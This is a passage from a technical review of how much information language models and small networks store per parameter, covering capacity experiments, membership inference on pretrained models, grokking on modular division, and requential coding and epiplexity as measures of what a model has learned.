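However, every entity in these facts is a separate token, and the model has a table with one row of trainable weights for each token. There are three relations, so a dataset with three times as many facts has three times as many entities, and the table triples in length. The width and the exponential claim leave this table out. Basareh and colleagues also report the capacity with the table included:

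| Facts | Smallest width (mean of three runs) | Share of weights outside the table | Bits per weight outside the table | Bits per weight, counting all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.33 | 75% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.00 | 32% | 5.7 | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 14.33 | 8% | 25.7 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.00 | 1% | 151.6 | 2.18 |

A 16-bit weight cannot hold 151.6 bits, so nearly all of the information in the largest model must be in the table. If all weights are counted, the capacity settles at 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for datasets of 1,560 facts or more. Capacity therefore grows roughly linearly with the number of parameters, but with fewer bits per parameter than Morris and colleagues found.

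Two of their other experiments are consistent with this. In one, they kept the number of facts at 9,216 and reduced the vocabulary 48-fold, from 9,216 entities with one relation to 96 entities with 96 relations. The necessary width rose from 6 to 45. Counting all the weights, the capacity was about 2.2 bits per parameter for the largest vocabulary and 1.8 for the smallest. In the other, they kept the width at 8 and added layers. The number of facts the model could learn rose less than proportionally to depth, from 730 with one layer to 4,850 with sixteen. Including the table, though, the capacity was between 1.9 and 2.4 bits per parameter at every depth. Deeper models used most of their training budget before they converged, so a longer run might have raised their totals.

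### How much the training procedure matters

Basareh and colleagues' claims about training are better supported. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as earlier studies had done, the models needed to be much wider to learn the same facts. Also tuning weight decay and the learning-rate schedule made a large difference. So did showing the model every fact at every step, because random batches caused sudden jumps in the loss that took many steps to undo. They trained for up to 40,000 passes over the data.

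Part of the plateau that Morris and colleagues found could come from too little training. With a fixed batch size B and a fixed number of steps T, a model sees each of N strings BT/N times on average, so it sees each string less often as the dataset grows. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) put capacity for facts at 2 bits per parameter. According to Basareh and colleagues, this fell to 1 bit when the model saw each fact 100 times instead of 1,000.

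Simpler networks behave similarly. In *Memory 1*, Ziming Liu trained a single linear layer to give random labels to random inputs. The number of labels it learned rose one for one with the size of the dataset and then levelled off, though with an unsuitable learning rate the plateau rose or fell instead of staying flat. A finite random sample has accidental regularities, just as 100 tosses of a fair coin may give 52 heads. The layer seems to learn the labels that fit these regularities, and Liu found that it does not simply store items one by one. So a network can share weights among many examples even when the data contain no general rule.

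Liu's *Memory 2* reports a capacity of about 1 bit per parameter for a linear layer and about 2.4 for a network with two layers of weights. The activation function, the simple nonlinear operation between layers, also affects capacity per parameter. When Liu widened only the hidden layers of a three-layer network, the stored bits grew in proportion to the width, but the number of weights grew roughly with its square, so the capacity per weight fell. In small networks trained on modular division, the estimate is as low as 0.785 bits per parameter.

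The number of bits a model can store per parameter therefore depends on the architecture, the data and the training, and 3.6 is near the top of the range. For step 1, the exact value matters only when a model has few training tokens per parameter. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model reaches its capacity at about 2 training tokens per parameter, compared with about half a token at 1 bit.

Basareh and colleagues also tested facts with structure. In one dataset every relation was symmetric, like "is a sibling of", so half of the facts followed from the other half. In another, one relation followed from the other two, as "grandmother" follows from "mother" and "parent". From 360 facts upwards, the fully tuned models learned both datasets at a smaller width than they needed for random facts. With the limited tuning, the models needed the same width for all three datasets. So a model with too little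 room can use structure to save space, as step 4 predicts, but lack of room alone did not make it do so. Basareh and colleagues did not examine how the models saved space, so it is unclear whether the models applied a rule or only stored related facts in overlapping weights.

### From random strings to text

Morris and colleagues also trained models on web text, using a large model trained on much more text as the reference. Across the study they trained hundreds of models, from 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. For a model of a given size, unintended memorization rose as they added text until it reached about the capacity measured with random strings, then fell as they added more. The loss on new text also had a peak near the point where the information in the dataset matched the model's capacity.

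In double descent, the loss rises to a peak and then falls again as the data or the model grows. At the peak, the model has just enough capacity to fit its training set. Very few settings of the weights achieve this fit, and the details of the training texts determine those settings almost completely, so the model predicts other text poorly. When there is more text than the model can fit, it gains more by learning what the texts have in common than by memorizing their details. Kajitsuka and Sato note that measuring memorization capacity helps find the model size at which this change happens.

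This is the best evidence so far that a lack of room affects what a model learns, since the peak moves with capacity. It is weaker evidence for Morris and colleagues' theory that a full model generalizes because it has to share information between examples. A larger dataset gives any model more to learn from, so loss on new text would fall as the data grew even if the model had room to spare. We can also learn little from the result about what kind of information a model shares between examples. A model that stored each common phrase once would memorize less about individual documents and predict new ones better, without learning any general algorithm.

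In the first version of the paper, from May 2025, Morris and colleagues described the change as the start of "grokking". The word usually means that a network fits its training set early and begins to generalize much later in the same run. They compared separate models trained on different amounts of text, so the change they found comes with more data, not with longer training on the same data. The abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, no longer uses the word.

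The measured amount of memorization also depends on the reference model. If the reference is weak, what the trained model learned about grammar counts as memorization. If the reference is very strong, the measure can miss real memorization. Suppose a text takes 100 bits under a strong reference, and a small model needs 120 bits if it trained on the text and 160 if it didn't. The small model has stored something about the text, but the formula gives zero unintended memorization because the reference still needs fewer bits. Ghosh and colleagues compare a model with one that never trained on the string, and their test would give a score of 0.25. Random strings don't have this problem, so the capacity estimate is more reliable than the curves for text.

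### Whether pretrained models are full

Wei and colleagues tested whether a model's loss on a passage can show that the passage was in its training data. Such tests are called membership inference, and a model's capacity limits how well they can work. If Llama 3 8B spread all its capacity evenly over its training tokens, it would hold about 2 bits on a 1,000-token document, which would be very hard to detect. Morris and colleagues found that membership inference gets closer to guessing as the dataset grows relative to the model.

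Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), using models trained for one epoch at 20 tokens per parameter. For each model size, they trained 128 comparison models, each on a random half of a pool of documents, to see how the loss on a document differs between models that trained on it and models that did not. The scores below use the same scale as those for the planted passages, where 0.5 is chance.

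| Parameters | Score |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

Every model had the same number of tokens per parameter, so if capacity alone determined the scores, they would be about equal, as Hayes and colleagues had expected. They suggest that small differences between training runs may matter, or that 20 tokens per parameter is not the right ratio at every size.

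The low scores also suggest that these models are not full of details about individual documents. The model with 140 million parameters trained on 7 million documents of about 400 tokens each, so at 3.6 bits per parameter it could store about 72 bits per document. If it had used all of that capacity for document details, its total loss on a training document would be about 72 bits lower than that of a model that had not trained on the document. With 128 models for comparison, a difference that large should be easy to detect, unless the loss on the same document varies a great deal from model to model. A score of 0.683 therefore points to much less storage than the maximum. The rest of the capacity may hold general patterns or be unused, and membership inference cannot distinguish between the two.

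Capacity experiments measure what a model can store after seeing the same data hundreds or thousands of times, whereas one-pass training shows it the data only once. Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model once on its full dataset and got a score of 0.620. When they trained the same design twice on half of the data, for the same total number of tokens, the score rose to 0.744. The second model also had twice as many parameters per document, so the experiment does not separate the effects of repetition and capacity.

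## Modular division: whether too little capacity makes a model generalize

Morris and colleagues suggested that a model generalizes once it has no capacity left to memorize individual examples. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested this idea on modular division, a task with a short exact rule and a known amount of information to memorize. Many of their small transformers learned the rule without first memorizing the training answers, although by the usual estimate the models had enough capacity to memorize every answer.

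### Modular division and grokking

Modular arithmetic uses only the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by p, which here is a prime number. Dividing a by b means finding the number c for which c × b leaves the remainder a. With p = 7, dividing 2 by 6 gives 5, because 5 × 6 = 30, which leaves a remainder of 2. Division by 0 has no answer, so there are p(p − 1) problems. The model receives each number as a separate symbol with no information about its size or order, so at first the problems look like a table of unrelated entries.

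A much shorter description exists, because every number except 0 is a power of a single number. When p = 7, that number can be 3, whose first six powers leave the remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Here 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, so dividing 2 by 6 means subtracting their exponents, which gives 2 − 3 = −1. The remainders repeat every six powers, so an exponent of −1 is equivalent to 5, and the fifth power of 3 leaves 5. A network that arranges the nonzero numbers around this cycle can divide any of them by subtracting exponents.

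Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer on half of the division problems for p = 97. It got nearly all the training problems right within 1,000 steps but took close to a million to do as well on the held-out problems, with very little generalization before step 100,000. They named this pattern grokking. The transformer had about 400,000 weights besides those in its token tables, while the training answers hold only about 31,000 bits, so it could have kept the memorized answers indefinitely. It still reached a solution that worked on new problems. The run didn't use weight decay, which often helps networks generalize on these tasks.

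Power and colleagues found that more training data shortens the delay between the rise in training accuracy and the rise in test accuracy. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that a transformer learning modular addition with p = 113 generalized immediately when trained on at least 60% of the pairs.

### Two times to compare

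Song and Ye trained transformers with two layers and one attention head, and varied the width from 10 to 1,000. They trained each model on a random half of the division problems for at most 5,000 epochs. They used ten random seeds for every combination of prime and width.

They then compared two times for each model size. The generalization time is the number of epochs until the model gets 99% of the held-out problems right. The memorization time is the number of epochs until a model of the same size gets 99% of a set of random labels right. These labels contain as many bits as the division answers but follow no rule, so the second time measures how fast the model would memorize if it could not generalize.

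For p = 113 there are 113 × 112 = 12,656 problems, and half of them is 6,328. Song and Ye count log₂ 115, or about 6.85 bits, for each answer, because the vocabulary also includes a division sign and an equals sign. They measured the capacity of their models with the method that Morris and colleagues used for random strings, and got 0.785 bits per parameter. The number of parameters needed to store all the answers is then

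$$\frac{6{,}328 \times \log_2 115}{0.785} \approx \frac{43{,}300}{0.785} \approx 55{,}000$$

which corresponds to a width of 38. If a shortage of room is what makes a model generalize, smaller models should learn the rule and larger ones should memorize first.

### Three regimes

The smallest models learned neither the training problems nor the held-out ones within 5,000 epochs. For p = 113, the smallest models to get nearly every problem right had slightly fewer than 55,000 parameters. According to the capacity estimate, they could not have stored all the answers, so they must have found a shorter solution, as step 4 predicts. But only a narrow range of model sizes is too small to memorize the answers and still large enough to succeed, and just below that range training fails altogether.

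Above 55,000 parameters, the models still generalized without a delay. Song and Ye measured the delay as the number of epochs between 99% training accuracy and 98% test accuracy, and counted a model size as grokking only if all ten runs had a delay. For p = 107, a model of width 62 has 2.8 times as many parameters as it needs to store the answers, and at least one of its ten runs had no delay. For p = 113, a model of the same width has 2.5 times as many as it needs, and all ten runs had a delay. The third regime, in which models memorize first and generalize later, therefore starts at sizes well above what is needed to store the answers.

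The delays are far shorter than the delay that made grokking famous. At widths 62 to 66 for p = 113, the shortest delay in ten runs was 2 or 3 epochs. In one run at width 128, training accuracy reached 99% at epoch 55 and test accuracy did so at epoch 95.

Song and Ye also examined ten models of width 128 by splitting each output layer into about 50 wave-like patterns that repeat around the cycle of powers. Between four and nine of these patterns were much stronger than the rest. Removing the strong patterns cut median accuracy from 99.5% to 53.4%, while keeping only those patterns left it at 94.0%. Removing the same number of other patterns made almost no difference. So a few components contribute to the answer to every problem, which is good evidence for a shared mechanism. These models had at least ten times as many parameters as they needed to store the training answers, so lack of capacity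 did not produce the mechanism. Weight decay, which Song and Ye used in their main experiments, may have contributed.

### Why spare room does not lead to memorization

Memorizing takes a long time even when a model has more than enough capacity. Song and Ye gave models of several sizes the random labels for p = 113, with two runs at each size:

| Width | Parameters | Capacity as a multiple of the labels' bits | Mean epochs to memorize |
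|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91,750 | 1.7 | over 30,000 |
| 52 | 98,748 | 1.8 | over 30,000 |
| 56 | 113,512 | 2.1 | about 11,000 |
| 64 | 146,112 | 2.6 | 814 |
| 216 | 1,543,752 | 28 | 17 |

Across different datasets and model sizes, the memorization time depended almost entirely on the capacity fraction f, which is the number of bits in the labels divided by the capacity of the model:

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.07\, e^{11.1 f}$$

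The formula gives about 37 epochs if the labels would fill a tenth of the model's capacity, about 190 at a quarter, and about 3,100 at a half. It understates the increase because the fit leaves out runs that had not finished after 5,000 epochs. At width 56, the formula gives about 2,700 epochs, but the two runs took 10,416 and 11,724.

As models grow, generalization time falls much less steeply than memorization time, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of parameters. A small model therefore learns the rule before it can memorize the answers. The delay appears once the model is large enough for the two times to be equal. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, had already described grokking as a competition between memorizing and generalizing, and found that larger models can fit more random labels. Song and Ye added a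 way to predict from the two speeds which process finishes first.

Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the model size at which the times crossed was almost perfectly rank-correlated (0.988) with the size at which grokking began. The crossing size also predicted the onset of grokking better than capacity alone did, but grokking typically began at a size about 32% smaller. The two measurements are not fully independent, since the generalization time and the delay both come from the same test-accuracy curve.

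Limited capacity seems to matter gradually, by slowing memorization long before the model is full. A model with 1.8 times the necessary capacity failed to fit the random labels in 30,000 epochs, so a defender of the shortage argument could argue that the small models were short of capacity in practice. This argument has some merit, because the capacity estimate adds up partly stored answers, while the memorization time requires 99% of them to be right. Song and Ye also measured training accuracy with dropout switched on, which makes memorization look two to fourteen times slower, with the largest effect in narrow models. Still, the size at which grokking begins is a poor match for the size at which the answers first fit.

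### Larger primes

A larger prime means more answers to memorize, so a model must be larger before it can memorize quickly, and a larger model also generalizes sooner. Song and Ye fitted curves to the time to memorize and the time to generalize, then extended them to larger primes. The fits gave a range of model sizes that grok, which narrowed as the prime grew and disappeared at about p = 168, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193. Beyond that prime, no model size should grok in every run.

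They then trained models on larger primes to check. At p = 193, 197 and 199, no model size they tried had a delay in all ten runs. At 199, 157 of the 190 runs had no delay. The limit is only approximate, because five combinations of prime and width at 173, 181 and 191 still had a delay in every run. At p = 197, they also trained on a smaller share of the problems, which leaves fewer answers to memorize. Grokking then returned, starting at about 760,000 parameters with 40% of the problems and at about 110,000 with 25%.

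The explanation behind the prediction fared worse than the prediction. Song and Ye measured the two times directly at six primes from 173 to 197, and the times still crossed, although the fitted curves did not. The fits are unreliable for large models. For example, the refitted memorization curve behind the prediction gives about 5 epochs for the model of width 216 in the table, which took 17.

### When less room means no rule at all

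Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, instead trained a network on modular addition and forced the input through a bottleneck, a narrow layer that passes on only a few numbers. With a bottleneck of 1 or 2, the network could not fit its training problems. With 4 or 8, it memorized them but had still not generalized after 50,000 steps. From 16 upwards it grokked, and the median delay fell from 15,000 steps at 16 to 5,250 at 128. A tighter restriction therefore delayed generalization or prevented it. This does not contradict Song and Ye, because a bottleneck limits how a network can combine its inputs more than it limits the number of weights.

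Kam and colleagues also built a network that cannot memorize. Each hidden unit raises its input to a fixed power, so the network can produce only a handful of functions, however wide it is. They ran it 585 times on 39 modular tasks. In 75 of those runs the network could express the task, and it learned the task in 74 of them, with almost no gap between training and test accuracy. In the other 510 runs it stayed at chance even on its training problems. A network that cannot memorize therefore learns the rule if it can express it, and otherwise learns nothing.

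A model can also fail to learn a rule that exists. Power and colleagues trained their transformer on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, and it never generalized within the training budget, even with 95% of the table to learn from. In *Too Big to Think*, a 2025 paper on pre-trained transformers, one model trained on arithmetic for 1.5 million iterations. Its accuracy levelled off near 98% on the kinds of problems it had trained on and stayed at 0% on a kind held out of training.

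### What this suggests for one-pass training

These experiments suggest how one-pass training could make a model generalize even when it has capacity to spare. This is an inference, because Song and Ye trained for many epochs. Their model of width 216 could have stored the random labels 28 times over, and it still took 17 epochs to learn them. A language model that sees a page once gets one chance to store its details, but every further example of a common pattern helps it learn that pattern. If storing details takes repetition, the model can learn the common patterns rather than the details even when its weights have space for both.

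Passages planted only once in the Hubble models' training data left almost no trace, even though the larger model had the capacity to store them. This result fits the account. If the account is right, a model could learn shared patterns even if step 1 fails.

A weak point in the inference is that generalizing was slow too. The run at width 128 took 95 epochs to reach 99% on held-out problems, so a single pass over 6,328 problems would have been too short for either process. A text corpus has far more examples of each common pattern, which should help, but nobody in these studies measured the two times on language.

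The numbers also depend heavily on the setup. For modular addition and multiplication, grokking began at about 40% of the size that the crossing predicted. When Song and Ye varied the weight decay, that share ranged from 22% to 70%, and for deeper models they had too few usable cases to test the prediction. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) used an analysis of how large the weights are to produce grokking on images, language and molecules and to remove it from arithmetic. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) measured how often grokking occurs across many runs of a transformer with about 12,000 parameters. The largest models in the modular division experiments had about 32 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a modern language model.

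A language model can also reduce its loss by learning heuristics instead of a general algorithm, an option that modular division mostly lacks. In the run by Power and colleagues, test accuracy stayed near chance for 100,000 steps, so a partly correct rule seems to have helped the model very little. In text, a heuristic that makes the next word slightly easier to predict lowers the loss at once, and training may find it long before any general algorithm. The storage argument favours the algorithm once it covers enough cases. But if a model learns whatever it can find fastest, it may learn the heuristic first, leaving little loss for the algorithm to remove.

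## Compressing a language model by replaying its training

Step 1 compares the information in a corpus with the most that the weights could store, but a model could take in much less than that in one pass. The membership tests by Hayes and colleagues pointed that way, though these tests cannot distinguish space used for general patterns from unused space. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) measured the total information a model had taken in by working out how short a message could be and still let a receiver rebuild the model.

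The length of such a message is an upper limit on the information in the model. If the message is shorter than the capacity of the weights, the model has unused capacity. A longer message is inconclusive, because a shorter one may exist.

### Why older codes overstate the information

The obvious message is the list of weights, rounded to save space. This rounding is called quantization, and engineers can usually round a language model's weights to about 4 bits each with little loss of accuracy. But the message's length grows in proportion to the number of weights and cannot fall below 1 bit per weight, whatever the model has learned. Qiu and colleagues give the example of a model with billions of weights trained on only a few data points. A receiver could rebuild it from the random seed, the training program and those data points, yet the rounded weights would still take billions of bits.

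The prequential code avoids sending the weights by sending the training data and having the receiver repeat the training. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, used it to show that neural networks can give short descriptions of their data despite having many weights. The sender and the receiver both have the 50,000 CIFAR10 training pictures, and the sender must transmit the labels. Without a model, this takes 166,000 bits. Sending the 32-bit weights of a good network takes more than 428 million bits, and sending a pruned and rounded network still takes more than 14 million. With the prequential code, both sides retrain their network as more labels arrive, and the whole message took 45,300 bits. The final network classified 93.3% of new pictures correctly.

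The code is so short because a picture almost determines its label. Text is much less predictable, and the prequential code has to reproduce the exact text. Its expected length is

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{preq}}] = \sum_t H(X_t) + \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(P^* \,\|\, P_t)\right]$$

H(X_t) is the randomness of batch t, P\* is the true distribution of the text, and P_t is the model before it trains on that batch. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to encode data using the wrong probabilities. The first sum keeps growing even after the model has stopped learning. If a token takes about 3 bits to encode, 20 tokens per weight make a message of about 60 bits per weight, nearly twice the size of the 32-bit weights themselves.

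Researchers often subtract the randomness to estimate what the model alone contains. They take the loss on each batch just before the model trained on it, and subtract the loss of the finished model P_T on the same batch:

$$L(P_T) \approx \sum_t \left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P_t(X_t)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{P_T(X_t)}\right]$$

This is the area between the loss curve and the final loss, and *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses it as the description length of the final model. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops a related measure and warns that information absorbed in this sense is an improvement in prediction by one particular learning algorithm and does not describe how the model represents what it has learned.

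Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, worked out how the estimate grows. In one-pass training, the part of the loss that depends on the number of tokens D falls roughly as B/D^β, where B is a constant and β is about 0.37. Adding up the excess over the final loss gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{D} \frac{B}{k^{\beta}} - D\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}} \;\approx\; \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\, B\, D^{1-\beta}$$

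The estimated information therefore grows as D to the power 0.63, so doubling the data adds only about 55%. For the open Pythia models, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the fitted estimate is 600,000 bits times the square root of the number of weights. A model with a billion weights would then hold about 19 bits per weight, and the figure falls below 4 bits per weight only at 20 to 30 billion weights.

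An estimate this large cannot show that a model has spare room. It is also not a true upper limit, because it is the difference between two code lengths that may both be too long. The subtraction relies on symmetry of information, a theorem that assumes unlimited computing time. Goldberg and colleagues note that time-limited versions of the theorem do not hold in general.

### Sending a choice instead of a text

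Requential coding starts from the observation that the receiver does not need the exact text the model trained on. Other text drawn from the same distribution would produce a model about as good, and the receiver's own partly trained model can already generate much of it. The procedure has five steps:

1. The sender and the receiver start with the same untrained model, called the student, and the same random seed.
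2. The seed lets both of them generate the same numbered list of candidate batches, all sampled from the student.
3. The sender also has a teacher, a model that trains on real text. The sender accepts one candidate by a random rule, which ensures that the accepted batch has the same distribution as a sample from the teacher.
4. The sender transmits only the number of the accepted candidate.
5. Both of them train the student on that batch and return to step 2 with the improved student.

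The receiver never needs the teacher. At the end, both sides hold the same trained student, and the messages together are its code.

Suppose a language has only two tokens, "yes" and "no". The teacher gives "yes" a probability of 3/4, and the student gives it 1/2. The simplest rule always accepts a candidate "yes" and accepts a candidate "no" one time in three. Of every six candidates, three are "yes" and all three pass, while three are "no" and one passes. Three quarters of the accepted tokens are then "yes", as the teacher requires, and the sender goes through 1.5 candidates on average. More efficient rules bring the length of the message close to the divergence between the teacher Q and the student P:

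$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \tfrac{3}{4}\log_2\frac{3/4}{1/2} + \tfrac{1}{4}\log_2\frac{1/4}{1/2} \approx 0.189 \text{ bits per token}$$

Qiu and colleagues prove that the message needs at most KL + 2 log₂(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits on average, where KL is the divergence for the whole batch. The added terms would outweigh the saving if the sender transmitted one token at a time, but they hardly matter for a large batch. The table applies the formula to a batch of 500,000 independent tokens from the two-token language. For comparison, it also gives the number of bits needed to send a particular batch of real text with the student's probabilities, as the prequential code does, assuming "yes" also makes up three quarters of the real text.

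| Student's probability of "yes" | Prequential cost (bits) | Requential cost (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 802,000 | 396,000 |
| 0.50 | 500,000 | 94,400 |
| 0.70 | 410,000 | 4,500 |
| 0.75 | 406,000 | 5 |

Once the student matches the teacher, it has nothing more to learn, and the requential code length drops almost to zero. The prequential code length stays above 400,000 bits because the exact order of the tokens is random.

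Sending a model this way is impractical because the sender has to search through about 2 to the power KL candidates to find a suitable one. Even for the 4,500-bit message, that number has more than 1,300 digits. Qiu and colleagues therefore calculate the length of the message without sending it. They sample each batch directly from the teacher, train the student on it, and add up the divergences, which takes about 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training. The receiver could decode a message in about the time of one training run, because the random number generator can produce candidate number i without producing the earlier ones.

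The length of the code depends on the teacher, which must predict better than the student to be useful but makes every message long if it is far ahead. Qiu and colleagues use a teacher with the same design and starting weights as the student, so the divergence between them begins at zero. They also average the teacher's weights over recent steps, which removes noise that the student would otherwise have to copy. At intervals they replace the teacher with a copy of the student and train it on real text until its loss matches the old teacher's, leaving the student unchanged. The new teacher predicts as well as the old one but is usually closer to the student, so later messages are shorter.

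### How many bits the trained models need

In the main comparison, Qiu and colleagues trained transformers with 100 million weights on 2 billion tokens. They used web text split into characters, web text split into ordinary tokens, and small greyscale pictures with one token per pixel. The requential code was 10 to 100 times shorter per token than the prequential code. On all three datasets, the whole requential code took less than 4 bits per weight, and far less on the character text and the pictures. The prequential code was longer than the weights stored at 32 bits each.

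For models trained at 20 tokens per parameter, the code came to about 1 bit per weight, or 0.05 bits per token of training text. The bits per weight fell as the models grew, following a power law if the smallest models are excluded.

Larger models also needed fewer bits in total to predict equally well. Qiu and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same data, with 1.7 million to 247 million weights for characters and pixels and up to 1 billion for ordinary web text. They measured the length of each model's code when it reached the smallest model's final loss. For the larger models, the code took far less than 1 bit per weight, which quantization cannot achieve. They also trained ensembles of one, two, four or eight models, each with 77 million weights. The models trained on the same accepted batches from different random starting points, and the receiver averaged their predictions.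 The larger ensembles reached the same loss with fewer bits.

These results fit Sutskever's argument better than Hinton's, since a shortage of connections should produce the tightest compression in the smallest models. But part of the larger models' advantage comes from the extra computation needed to replay their training, because extra computation can shorten a code. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a larger model could help to code a smaller model's training data, which might shorten the smaller model's code too.

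### From short codes to guarantees

Because few models have short codes, a short code also limits how much a model can overfit. The 2025 paper by Finzi and colleagues turned this idea into a bound for language models. Simplified a little, it is

$$\text{loss on new tokens} \;\le\; \text{training loss} + C\ln V + (\Sigma+\sqrt{2})\sqrt{C}, \qquad C \approx \frac{L \ln 2}{D}$$

L is the length of the model's code in bits, D is the number of training tokens, V is the size of the vocabulary, and Σ depends on how much the loss varies from token to token. Losses are measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each), and the bound holds with high probability. Earlier bounds for language models treated whole documents as the unit of data, and they required compressing the models so much that their performance collapsed.

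With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, 20 training tokens per weight and 4 bits per weight, C is 0.139, and the terms C ln V and √(2C) add up to about 2.0 nats. With 1 bit per weight, they add up to about 0.64. Guessing at random gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so both bounds are informative, but the 1-bit bound is much tighter. Qiu and colleagues found that their bound was tighter than one based on 4-bit weights would be, even if rounding the weights did not increase the loss. On character text, their bound on the gap between training loss and loss on new tokens was 0.26 nats for the largest model, and it shrank as models grew.

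Since the training loss in a single pass already reflects unseen text, the bound is useful mainly as an explanation. It shows that compressibility alone rules out a large gap, but not why the models are so compressible. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own estimate, which would have been different if the loss had followed another curve. The bound also covers only the next token, redrawn in contexts from the training text, so it cannot guarantee that a model will do well on new types of problem.

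Qiu and colleagues also trained a model for many epochs on 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but the penalty for the length of the code rose faster, and the bound was tightest after about one epoch. The bound correctly predicts that repeating the data eventually does harm, but it predicts the harm too early, since Muennighoff and colleagues saw little harm from training for four epochs. One reason is that the code gets longer with every training step, even if the model later forgets what it learned in that step.

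### Whether the weights are full

Step 1 is true of these models, but if they were short of space, their weights should be full, and they don't seem to be at 20 tokens per parameter. If each weight can hold 3.6 bits, as in the experiments with random strings, a model that can be coded in 1 bit per weight has used at most 28% of its capacity. Limited space therefore cannot be the whole reason these models compress their data. They had room to store more of the text but didn't, which fits steps 2 and 3 better.

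How much spare capacity the models have depends on which capacity estimate is right. If a weight can hold 2 bits, as found for stored facts, the models would be at most half full. Under the lowest estimates, of 1 bit or less, only the largest models clearly have room to spare, because their codes take the fewest bits per weight.

Another difficulty is that the code describes the student, which trains only on samples from the teacher, while an ordinary model trains directly on real text, as the teacher does. If the teacher has stored a telephone number from one web page, its samples will probably never include that number, so the student will not learn it and the code will not count it. The experiments therefore show that a model can predict about as well with few bits, but an ordinary model may contain more. The missing details probably amount to little information, since passages planted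 once in the Hubble models left almost no trace, but no one has measured them here.

However, the code also keeps information that the student learns early and later loses. This inflates the estimate, so the student's true content may be well below 1 bit per weight. Qiu and colleagues regard removing this waste as an open problem. They must also run the teacher and the student together from the start, so they cannot apply the method to a finished model whose training they do not control.

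The result also may not hold for models trained on much more than 20 tokens per parameter. If the requential code grew with the data at the rate Finzi and colleagues derived for the older estimate, a code of 1 bit per weight at 20 tokens per parameter would reach 3.6 bits at about 150 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 8B was trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter. When Qiu and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same 2 billion tokens, 4-bit weights gave competitive bounds only for the small, overtrained models, which suggests that those models' requential codes had grown to near 4 bits per weight. These measurements cannot rule out that a heavily overtrained model is short of space.

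### Epiplexity, the learnable part of a dataset

The same method can compare datasets. Qiu and colleagues trained a model for one epoch on 5 billion tokens from each of several sources and measured the length of the model's code. Random strings and endlessly repeated strings both gave short codes. Pictures gave a longer code and text the longest, although text is more predictable than raw pixels. The prequential code had similar lengths for random strings, pictures and text, because most of its length came from randomness in the data.

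Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, call the learnable part of a dataset its epiplexity. They define it through a two-part code with a time limit. Among all programs P that can assign probabilities to the data X within T steps, let P\* be the one with the shortest total description:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\left\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}, \qquad \text{epiplexity} = |P^*|$$

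The rest of the total is the time-bounded entropy, the expected length of the data given P\*. This is the part that still looks random to an observer with that much computing power. For example, the output of a good pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity and nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy.

Simple simulations show how entropy and epiplexity can vary separately. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells that changes step by step. Each cell's new colour depends on its old colour and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict the row after 48 steps under three rules that are equally short to write down. Under rule 15, the result is periodic and the models quickly learned to predict it, so both entropy and epiplexity were small. Under rule 30, the models made no progress, so entropy was high and there was almost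 no epiplexity. Rule 54 produces partly predictable patterns, and the loss kept falling slowly as the models learned more of them, so epiplexity was high.

On real data, epiplexity was always a tiny fraction of the total information. It was highest for web text, lower for chess games and lowest for pictures, where more than 99% of the information was random. Epiplexity also depends on the order of the data. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games in two formats, with the final position either before or after the moves. Putting the position first made the games harder to predict but raised epiplexity. With further training, the position-first models matched the others at chess puzzles and did much better at judging which side was ahead.

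Epiplexity measures how much a model has learned, but the authors warn that it does not guarantee success on any particular new task. It also does not show whether the model learned a shared mechanism or many separate patterns, because a long table lengthens P\* just as a long algorithm does.

In another experiment with rule 54, more epiplexity was a sign that the model had not found the general rule. Some models predicted the final state directly, and others wrote out the intermediate states. With a small computing budget, direct prediction gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity at first rose with the budget. Finzi and colleagues think these models were learning more of the automaton's shapes and how they collide. Above a certain budget, writing out the intermediate states suddenly gave the shorter description, and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because those models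 had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly.

This is a problem for step 4. The rule is the shortest description of the data, but it takes many steps to run, and a model that cannot run that many can predict better with a large collection of special patterns. Finzi and colleagues expect such sudden simplification to be rare in natural data, where more computation should normally reveal more structure. Because a language model has a fixed amount of computation for each token, it may be unable to use the most compact algorithm even when its weights have plenty of room for it.

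## Networks trained under an explicit price or limit on their size

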